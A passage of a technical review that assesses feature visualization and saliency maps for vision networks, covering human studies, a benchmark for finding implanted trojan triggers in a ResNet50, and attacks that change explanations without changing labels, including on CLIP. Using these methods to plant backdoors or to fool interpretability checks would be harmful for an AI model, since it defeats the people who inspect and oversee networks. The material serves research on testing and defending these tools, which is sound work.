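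The low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying. These layers detect edges and colours, in which two photographs of cats may be only slightly more alike than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza. The denominator of *s* is then small, and Geirhos and colleagues excluded a few layers where it was below 0.01. They also accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because a picture that explains the response to cats should activate the units that detect parts of cats.

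Some of the gap may come from where features appear in the image. The comparison counts each position in a channel as a separate activation (802,816 in the largest layer), so an ear in the top left corner doesn't match an ear in the bottom right. Photographs of one class often share a rough layout, with the object near the middle, while a visualization may repeat ears all over the image. Comparing the total activation of each channel would show how much of the gap remains when position is ignored.

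Visualizations might also fail because they are unlike the training images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the photograph baselines with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but new photographs, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to visualizations, except in the last few layers. So an unfamiliar photograph alone doesn't produce such low similarity.

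This control is useful but incomplete, because it compares photographs with other photographs from the same collection, while the main test compares photographs with a different kind of image. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the test would be detecting a difference in style that doesn't stop a picture from being informative.

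Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that class visualizations made with the 2017 method reach a high logit by a partly different route than photographs do. This is unsurprising because different mixtures of contributions can add up to the same logit.

The check is also easier for some methods than for others. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit pass automatically because they are photographs. VITAL would probably score well too, because it optimizes a picture's activations in several layers to match those of photographs. This is close to what the check measures, so a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't use those activations.

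### What the strongest response leaves open

Even a perfect search for the strongest response gives limited information about a unit. Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an image *x* whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues assume that a feature visualization finds both extremes exactly. The user then knows four things:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

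The feature visualization Φ(*f*) consists of the images with the weakest and strongest activation, along with those two activations. The user wants a rule that predicts *f*(*x*) for any other image *x* from Φ(*f*).

A rule that always guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule has a better guarantee for neural networks in general. For any unit *f* and any rule, there is another unit *f*′ with the same Φ for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

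Two functions of a single number *x* show why. Suppose that *x* is the contrast of the stripes in a picture, from 0 for plain grey to 1 for black and white:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x + 1.6\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$$

$$f_2(x) = 1.8x - 1.6\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$$

| Contrast *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Small ReLU networks can compute both functions exactly. For both, activation maximization produces full-contrast stripes and minimization produces plain grey. But $f_1$ barely responds to medium-contrast stripes, while $f_2$ responds almost fully. Whatever response the user predicts at *x* = 0.5 will therefore be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the two functions. Making the bends sharper brings this minimum error as close to 0.5 as we like.

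Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. The table summarizes when the extremes guarantee a correct prediction.

| What the user knows about *f* | Can the user predict *f*(*x*) to any desired accuracy? | Can the user tell whether *f*(*x*) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes a training loss | No | No |
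| It is piecewise linear, or always rises or always falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The failure for weighted sums arises when each pixel has its own limits. The strongest image then makes a pixel white if its weight is positive and black if it is negative, so the image does not show how large the weights are. Erhan and colleagues' method recovers a linear unit's filter exactly because it limits only the norm of the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make linear units predictable.

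The theorem's relevance to trained networks is disputable, because it shows that a misleading *f*′ exists but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they admit that estimating how often this happens would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which is an open problem. The theorem also uses a strict standard, the error at the single worst input, so a rule could predict the response to nearly every photograph and still fail.

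A stronger reason not to read too much into the theorem is that Geirhos and colleagues say it can be extended to the photographs that most excite a unit, yet the experiments below show that people predict activations rather well from such photographs. People therefore do better than the theorem would suggest, and it can't explain why photographs help them more than visualizations do. It does show that finding the strongest stimulus isn't enough to know what a unit does.

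The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, which Geirhos and colleagues tested on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started activation maximization from photographs and used the angle between successive gradients to estimate how far each unit was from linear. People tended to predict a unit's responses better when its gradients turned less over the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

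### Can people predict which photograph excites a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two new photographs would excite a channel of Inception-V1 more. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Participants based their prediction on nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least. The reference images were either synthetic ones made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

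The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they performed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The visualizations therefore helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

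A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs. With the same arrangement of references, the result was 91% for photographs, almost unchanged, and 72% for synthetic images. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Choosing channels for their clear visualizations instead of at random also made no significant difference, so an unlucky choice of channels doesn't seem to explain the result.

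The task may favour photographs because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by saying that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable, but participants can answer correctly without knowing what causes the response. For a channel that detects dogs' ears, a participant can succeed by choosing the photograph with a dog in it, without knowing that the channel responds to the ear rather than the whole dog. Feature visualization is supposed to be good at showing that difference.

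A later experiment gave visualizations a chance to show this advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered it with a grey-like square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They made one copy with the square where it reduced the activation most and another with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. Recruiting 323 people online, the researchers compared five kinds of reference:

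- synthetic images;
- photographs;
- a mixture of the two;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch;
- no references.

| Task | Synthetic references, % correct | Photographs, % correct | No references, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82 | 92 | Close to 50 |
| Choose between two photographs, second experiment, same arrangement | 72 | 91 | – |
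| Choose between two covered copies | About 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

On the task with covered copies, synthetic images and photographs helped about equally, and neither helped much. The mixed and blurred references gave similar results. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored 63%, as would one who always chose the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Most of the success on this task therefore required no knowledge of the channel.

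This result weakens the case for both photographs and visualizations. The photographs' advantage disappeared once participants had to find the important part of an image, which suggests that it came partly from recognizing similar scenes. But the synthetic images did no better than photographs even on a task designed around their supposed strength. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it sometimes covered the relevant feature only roughly, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

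In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task of choosing between two photographs and extended it to 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. To compare the networks fairly, they adjusted the optimization so that the visualizations reached similar levels of activation.

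People were right about 80% of the time for all the networks when they had photographs as references. No newer network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, although the networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer scored slightly worse. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, including an adversarially trained one whose synthetic images were much more useful than those of its ordinary counterpart.

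The most informative result came from a slightly harder version of the task, which Zimmermann and colleagues ran on two of the networks. In the standard task, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. In the harder version, they took the more strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile and kept the same reference images. That photograph still activates the unit more than almost all other photographs do, yet performance with synthetic references fell close to guessing, and performance with photographic references also dropped sharply.

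This is better evidence about trained networks than the theorem is, because it shows that in practice people learn little about slightly weaker responses from the strongest stimuli. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, and the researchers found no separate group of very high activations. Such a group would suggest that a unit responds to one thing at the extreme and something else just below it, which would make the comparison unfair. But a smaller difference between two activations is harder to see, so misunderstanding doesn't account for the whole drop.

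All three studies used some form of the 2017 method, and improved visualizations might do better. Fel and colleagues found that MACO's pictures helped people more than the 2017 method's did, but their study had no group that saw natural examples. It is therefore unknown whether MACO would beat well-chosen photographs.

### Looking for implanted flaws

Photographs can reveal only a network's responses to things that appear in the dataset, which limits their use for finding unknown faults. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthesized images could reveal trojans, which are associations deliberately trained into a network between a trigger and a wrong output. Because the experimenters choose the trigger, they know the correct explanation in advance.

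They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with 12 trojans of three types:

| Type | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to a picture | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | A jaguar-like style makes it answer "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in a picture | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

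Some patch and style triggers worked only in pictures of one class. A strawberry, for example, worked only in pictures of red wolves. Accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers then generated images with nine synthesis methods and kept the ten best for each trojan. They surveyed 1,000 people, divided into ten groups: one for each method and one that saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

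No single method helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. The form of feature visualization that represents the image by its Fourier waves, as the 2017 recipe does, was among the worst methods, while a form in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position was among the best. Both visualized the logit of the wrong class in the same damaged network, so the difference must come mainly from how each one restricts or guides the search for an image.

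Visualizing hidden units was less effective than visualizing the logit. Casper and colleagues visualized the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the logit of the wrong class, but the pictures did not help people much. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that pictures of individual units add distracting detail. This is a problem for anyone trying to understand a whole network one unit at a time.

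Other successful methods used an image generator to design a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when someone pastes it into a picture. Another searched for natural images whose activations resemble those of such patches. People scored highest when they saw the results of all nine methods, but the lead was not statistically significant.

The benchmark could overstate the value of these tools, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and real faults may be harder to find. A real investigator also has no list of eight possible answers. But the benchmark could also understate their value, because the survey tests only what people recognize at a glance. An investigator could add a suspected trigger to new pictures and see whether the network's classification changes.

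Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, in which the images already contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each method's attribution map matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Attribution is therefore not an easy substitute for feature visualization, even when the user already has an image that causes the error.

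### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Feature visualization is most defensible as a way to suggest explanations rather than prove them. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* warned that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues, despite their criticism, consider it useful for exploration. They recommend against using it to confirm an explanation and advise combining it with other methods, including examples from the dataset.

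Suppose the visualization of a hidden unit shows black and white stripes, while the photographs that excite the unit most show zebras. The unit might detect stripes, as the visualization suggests, or zebras, as the photographs suggest. To find out which, a researcher can compare the unit's responses to striped shirts, to zebras with their stripes covered and to horses. Photographs that excite the unit only moderately are also worth including, since people's predictions failed on those. If the striped shirts have no effect, the visualization was misleading.

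These checks are especially important when someone else supplies the network. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a model's owner can alter its feature visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

In the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw a mixture of synthetic images and photographs did no better than people who saw only one kind. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) had expected the precision of the synthetic images and the familiarity of the photographs to complement each other. But participants in the human studies could only look at the reference images and could not test their own ideas on the network. If visualizations are useful as hypotheses, much of their benefit should come from such tests.

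## Changing a saliency map with an imperceptible perturbation

A saliency map is easier to tamper with than a feature visualization, because an attacker only has to change the image, not the network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two images can look the same to a person and get the same label from a network, yet have very different saliency maps. They give the example of a pathologist who uses the map to see which part of a tissue image made the network call a tumour malignant. The map for a nearly identical image with the same diagnosis could direct the pathologist to a different part.

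### The goals of the attack and how to measure its success

Let *R*(*x*) be the saliency map of image *x*, scaled so that its values add up to 1. Within an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that changes the map most:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(R(x),\, R(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Here *D* measures how far the map has moved towards the attacker's goal. Ghorbani and colleagues, who published the paper in 2019, used three goals.

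| Goal | Quantity the attacker maximizes |
|---|---|
| Demote the top pixels | $-\sum_{j \in B} R_j(x+\delta)$, where *B* is the set of the *k* most important pixels in the original map |
| Shift the centre of mass | $\lVert C(x+\delta) - C(x) \rVert_2$, where *C* is the average pixel position, weighted by importance |
| Concentrate importance in a chosen region | $\sum_{j \in A} R_j(x+\delta)$, where *A* is the region |

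The attacker takes many small steps towards the goal and keeps the best image that still has the original label. The attacker needs the network's weights because each step follows a gradient.

The researchers used two measures to compare the maps before and after the perturbation. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps order all the pixels by importance. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* most important pixels that remain in the top *k*.

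Both measures ignore how far importance has moved. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the importance values 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0 and a perturbation shifts them one pixel to the right. The top-3 overlap falls from 100% to zero and the rank correlation from 1 to −0.6, although a person would see almost the same map. A grainy saliency map can therefore score badly on both measures while still highlighting the same part of the picture.

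### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet images on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a baseline, they moved every pixel value up or down by ε at random.

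Even the random changes had a large effect on the ranking of pixels. With ε at 8 of the 255 brightness levels, the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after was below 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so the overlap was still far above chance. The maps also kept much the same overall shape. The random changes mostly affected single pixels or small groups of pixels, as in the example of the shifted row.

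The deliberate attacks changed the maps much more, and substantially even at a budget of 2. Demoting the top pixels and shifting the centre of mass had similar effects on rank correlation and overlap, but the centre-of-mass attack moved the centre further. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this movement matched their visual impression of the change better than the other two measures did. None of the attacks changed the label, and the network's confidence hardly changed, though it rose in the paper's first three examples.

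There is less evidence that a perturbation can steer a map to a chosen place. In one picture of a trailer truck, a perturbation with a budget of 8 moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, whichever method produced the map. There are a few similar examples but no average result, because the attacker has to choose a suitable region for each image.

Integrated Gradients was the most robust method against both random and deliberate changes, though its overlap still fell below 30% under random noise and its map, like the others, stopped highlighting the truck. One likely reason for its robustness is that it averages gradients along the path from the reference image to the photograph, 100 of them in these experiments, so an attacker has to change many gradients at once. It also multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the reference image, which a small perturbation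 barely changes. DeepLIFT uses the same difference and was easier to attack, so that factor alone can't explain the robustness.

On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the methods ranked in the same order, but the maps were harder to change. Ghorbani and colleagues expected this because a small image has fewer pixels over which a perturbation's effects can add up. However, they also used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

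The same weakness affects influence functions, which estimate which training images, rather than which pixels, contributed most to a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues computed influence functions for a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers and attacked them on 200 test images. At a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one example, the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

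### What an unchanged label leaves free

The label only identifies the class with the highest logit. A network with logits of 8 and 3 for two classes gives the first a probability of 99.3%. With logits of 4 and 3.9, it gives the same label, but the probability is 52%. If an attack changed the first pair into the second, a large change in the saliency map would be reasonable, because the network would have lost most of its evidence for the class.

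The stable confidence in these experiments makes such an extreme case unlikely, but it doesn't rule out large changes in the logits. Logits of 20 and 5 give a probability above 99.99%, and so do logits of 12 and 2, but the logit that the saliency map explains has fallen by 8. For Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores must add up to the logit minus its value on the reference image, so the scores must also change before any rescaling. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) used a stricter attack that also penalizes changes in the network's output.

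Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that tests based on small perturbations measure the weakness of the network, not of the explanation method. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. Noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. One can hardly expect a network's saliency maps to stay the same when its predictions are that unstable.

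They propose comparing the map of an image *x* only with maps of images $\tilde x$ that are close to it and also have a similar logit for the predicted class *y*:

$$|S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde x)| \le \tau, \qquad \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

The idea is sound, but their tests use a weaker version of it. They set τ so high that the logit could change by almost any amount that left the label intact, and they put no limit on the other logits. Their score also averages over similar images, so it can be good even if an attacker could find one with a completely different map.

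Even if two images produce identical logits, their saliency maps needn't match. A network could recognize a dog mainly by its ears in one image and by its muzzle in the other, and produce the same logit. A plain gradient map also shows how the logit would change with small changes to the input, and this can differ greatly between two images with the same logit. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this, saying that the saliency map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images and that the maps differ because the network is fragile.

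The attack therefore shows that a map describes one exact image and may not apply to a nearly identical one, but it doesn't show that either map was miscalculated. Whether the network or the explanation method caused the change matters for comparing methods, but much less to the pathologist, who has only this network and would look in the wrong place in either case.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

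Two recent papers extend the attack to newer networks. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume an attacker who can't see the weights. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, use a method called X-Shift to attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

| | Attack of 2017 | EXIAA | X-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The network's weights | Its predictions and explanations, and a supply of other images | Its gradients, which anyone can compute for a public model |
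| What the attacker preserves | The label | Nothing by force, although the change in confidence is usually small | The label, through a penalty |
| Explanations attacked | Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP | Similarity between image patches and a text |
| Networks | SqueezeNet and a small CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 | Three CLIP vision transformers |

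EXIAA perturbs an image by mixing in pixel values from another picture. If the network's second most likely class for a photograph of a dog is "cat", the attacker takes a picture that the network classifies as a cat with very high confidence and finds the pixel values that the explanation marks as most important. The attacker then mixes a small fraction α of those values into the dog photograph. The attack takes one step and needs no gradients except any that the explanation method uses.

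Pesce and colleagues measured the change in a map as the sum of absolute differences divided by the sum of the original map's absolute values. They compared their attack with Gaussian noise. The table shows results for α = 0.06, with the top 20% of the positive pixel values mixed in. These settings can change a pixel by up to 15 brightness levels.

| Explanation | ResNet-18: attack / noise | ViT-B/16: attack / noise |
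|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 69% / 58% | 85% / 49% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72% / 63% | 77% / 33% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% / 58% | 129% / 69% |

At these settings, the attack changed the confidence in the original class by 2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 for noise.

On ResNet-18, noise changed the saliency maps nearly as much as the attack did, and for the smallest injections it changed two of the three explanations more. These results are better evidence that the maps are unstable in general than that the attack is effective. The results on the vision transformer are more convincing because the attack clearly changed the maps more than noise did. Some of that difference may still come from larger changes to the images, since the attacked images resembled the originals less than the noisy ones did.

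These percentages can't be compared with the overlap figures from 2017. If every value in a map became 1.5 times as large, the change by this measure would be 50%, although the ranking of the pixels would stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling each map to the same total.

### Heatmaps from CLIP

X-Shift attacks heatmaps that are computed from CLIP's vectors rather than from the input gradient. CLIP represents each image patch and each text as a vector, and the heatmap shows how similar each patch is to a text such as "bench". X-Shift changes the image so that chosen patches become more similar to another text, such as "ground", while CLIP still labels the picture "bench".

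Each step of Babadi and Karimipour's attack follows the gradient through the model, so in practice the attacker needs the weights or a service that returns gradients. The paper nonetheless describes the attacker as having partial access and says at one point that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters. The attack is realistic for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a closed model.

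They measured the change by dividing the number of top patches the two maps share by the number of patches that appear in either top set. A value of 1 means that the two maps have the same top patches.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

This ratio makes the change look larger than the overlap measure from 2017 would. For two sets of equal size, a ratio of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, and a ratio of 0.87 means that 93% did. The paper calls the manipulation substantial throughout, which fits ImageNet much better than Flickr30k. The ratio also describes the map for the attacker's text, so it doesn't directly measure how much the map for "bench" changed.

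Perturbations made for one CLIP model partly transferred to the others. Those made for ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on ViT-B/16 (a ratio of 0.59) as on ViT-B/32 itself (0.58). Those made for ViT-L/14 transferred less, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.86. Even so, transferred perturbations mostly preserved the overall order of the patches, with rank correlations between the clean and attacked maps of 0.87 to 0.99.

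The evidence that CLIP's outputs stayed stable is weak. The largest average change in any probability was 0.004, but Babadi and Karimipour also ran standard attacks that changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.001 to 0.006. A change of 0.004 can therefore be enough to flip a prediction, so the label is the only output that X-Shift clearly preserved.

The standard attacks also moved the heatmaps further than X-Shift did, though with a budget of 128 brightness levels instead of 4. X-Shift differs from them by keeping the label unchanged under a small budget. It is less clear which part of the method achieves this. When the researchers removed the term meant to redirect the heatmap, the ratio fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the heatmap moved more without it. The researchers interpret the same numbers as showing the opposite.

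X-Shift makes it likely that the problem extends beyond gradients. It also affects attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer's patches attend to one another. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training changes that protect gradient maps often fail to protect attention maps.

### Instability without an attacker

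Most people who look at a saliency map have no reason to suspect that someone has tampered with the image. An attack needs a precisely coordinated change to thousands of pixels, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. But maps can also change for ordinary reasons, such as image noise or the way a program encodes pixel values.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* measured how much saliency maps change under small amounts of noise and found large differences between networks. Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to weight the channels of a late layer, had an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. VarGrad scored 0.86 on one transformer, PVT-v2, and 73.5 on another, Swin. A few images with extreme values dominate the Swin average, so most VarGrad maps on Swin may be reasonably stable.

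The paper hypothesizes that noise pushes some patches across the borders of the windows in which Swin computes attention. This seems doubtful, because noise changes a patch's content, not its position. The same experiments show that stability isn't enough to recommend a method. Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, was very stable on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and didn't locate anything.

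Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found that saliency methods can be unreliable even without noise. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights and give identical outputs for every digit.

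A network with one pixel illustrates the effect on the explanations. The first version computes 2*x*, and the second receives *x* − 1 and computes 2(*x* − 1) + 2, which also equals 2*x*.

| Pixel | Output, both versions | Gradient, both versions | Gradient × input, first version | Gradient × input, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The plain gradient is the same in both versions. Gradient × input assigns all the importance to white pixels in one version and to black pixels in the other. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the reference image is all zeros, because zero means black in the first version and white in the second. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives 2 for the white pixel and 0 for the black one in both versions.

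Kindermans and colleagues got corresponding results on the digits. SmoothGrad didn't help, because all the noisy copies it averages have the same encoding. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image also failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to the digits instead of a constant. The checkerboard appeared in the maps, although the network's outputs had not changed. Subtracting the average training image from each photograph, a common preparation step, also shifts the input by a pattern.

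A fragile network can't explain this result, because the outputs match for every possible image. This makes it stronger evidence against the affected methods than the adversarial attacks are. A partial defence is that these methods measure importance relative to a reference, so comparing with black and comparing with white are different questions. Sarpong and Commey take this view and ask researchers to report the assumptions behind a map along with the map. But a user who doesn't know what zero stands for in the program can't tell which reference the map uses.

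Without an adversary, the importance of each problem depends on the method. Noise matters most to users of plain gradients who want to read the map pixel by pixel. If they only want to know which part of the picture the map highlights, the random-sign results are fairly reassuring, at least for SqueezeNet. They can also check by recomputing the map for a few slightly noisy copies of the picture. That check would miss the effect of a shifted input, because the shift alters every map in the same way. The encoding and the reference image are therefore a bigger concern than noise for users of gradient × input or Integrated Gradients, who can test both by computing the map with a second reference image.

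## Why saliency maps are fragile and what smoothing them costs

A saliency map can change completely while the output barely moves, because the map shows the output's slope, not its value. The maximum of two pixel values, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), is a simple example. At (1.00, 0.99), the output changes one-for-one with the first pixel and is unaffected by slight changes to the second, so the gradient is (1, 0). Raising the second pixel to 1.01 raises the output by only 1%, from 1.00 to 1.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), which moves all the importance to the second pixel. Moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) flips the map in the same way without changing the output.

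### Second derivatives

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the output by the dot product of δ and the gradient, and it changes the gradient by

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which pixel *i*'s derivative changes as pixel *j* gets brighter. If δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the output stays the same to first order, but *H*δ can still be large.

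The formula doesn't apply directly to the maximum, which a network can compute with one ReLU as *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Its Hessian is zero on both sides of a tie and undefined at the tie, where the whole change happens. Softplus is a version of the ReLU that bends gradually:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger β is, the more closely softplus follows the ReLU. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the gradient is (*s*, 1 − *s*), where $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$, and the Hessian is

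$$H = \beta s(1-s)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For β = 10, the factor in front is about 2.5 near a tie, so raising the second pixel by 0.02 should lower the first component of the gradient by 0.05. The component does fall from 0.525 to 0.475.

| Non-linearity | First gradient component at (1.00, 0.99) → (1.00, 1.01) | Output at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 → 0 | 1.000 → 1.010 |
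| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 1.003 → 1.013 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.525 → 0.475 | 1.064 → 1.074 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.502 → 0.498 | 1.688 → 1.698 |

The gradient becomes more stable as β falls, but the function looks less and less like a maximum.

Ghorbani and colleagues used the Hessian to explain why their attacks on saliency maps worked. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its map never changes. They then considered one unit with a curved non-linearity, *g*(*w*ᵀ*x*), and a perturbation of ε times the sign of each weight. The importance of every pixel changes by the fraction

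$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 \, \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

This contains the same sum, ε‖*w*‖₁, that makes attacks on the output work, so Ghorbani and colleagues expected larger images to have more fragile maps.

The one-unit model can't account for importance moving from one part of an image to another. The fraction is the same for every pixel, so changing it makes the map brighter or dimmer but keeps its shape. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled every map to the same total, which would cancel even that change. For importance to move from a truck to a cloud, the gradient has to combine at least two different patterns of weights.

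The appendix to their paper analyses a network with several such units, $\sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$. Each unit contributes its weight pattern $w_j$ to the gradient in proportion to $v_j g'$, and a perturbation changes these proportions by an amount that depends on $g''$. The map is therefore most sensitive to units near their bend, which are close to switching on or off. The change in the output depends on the slopes $g'$ of all the units, so an attacker who wants to change the prediction will generally move the image in a different direction from one who wants to change the map.

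In the maximum example, moving along (−1, 1) at a tie changes the gradient but not the output, and moving along (1, 1) does the reverse. These two directions are exactly perpendicular. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the map and the one that most changes the output, and described them as orthogonal. But almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The measurement therefore shows that the two weaknesses are largely separate, which is enough for an attacker who wants to change only the map.

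### Giving an image a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map of one photograph imitate the map of another. With *h* for the map, $h^t$ for the target map and *g* for the network's class probabilities, they searched for the perturbation δ that minimizes

$$\lVert h(x+\delta) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

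The second term penalizes any change in the probabilities. Minimizing the first term requires the derivative of the map, but in a ReLU network the derivative of a plain gradient map is zero almost everywhere. The search therefore replaced each ReLU with a softplus, usually raising β gradually from 10 to 100, and the finished image was tested on the original ReLU network.

They attacked six methods on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs:

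- plain gradients;
- gradient × input;
- Integrated Gradients;
- guided backpropagation;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs according to their contributions;
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before propagating backward.

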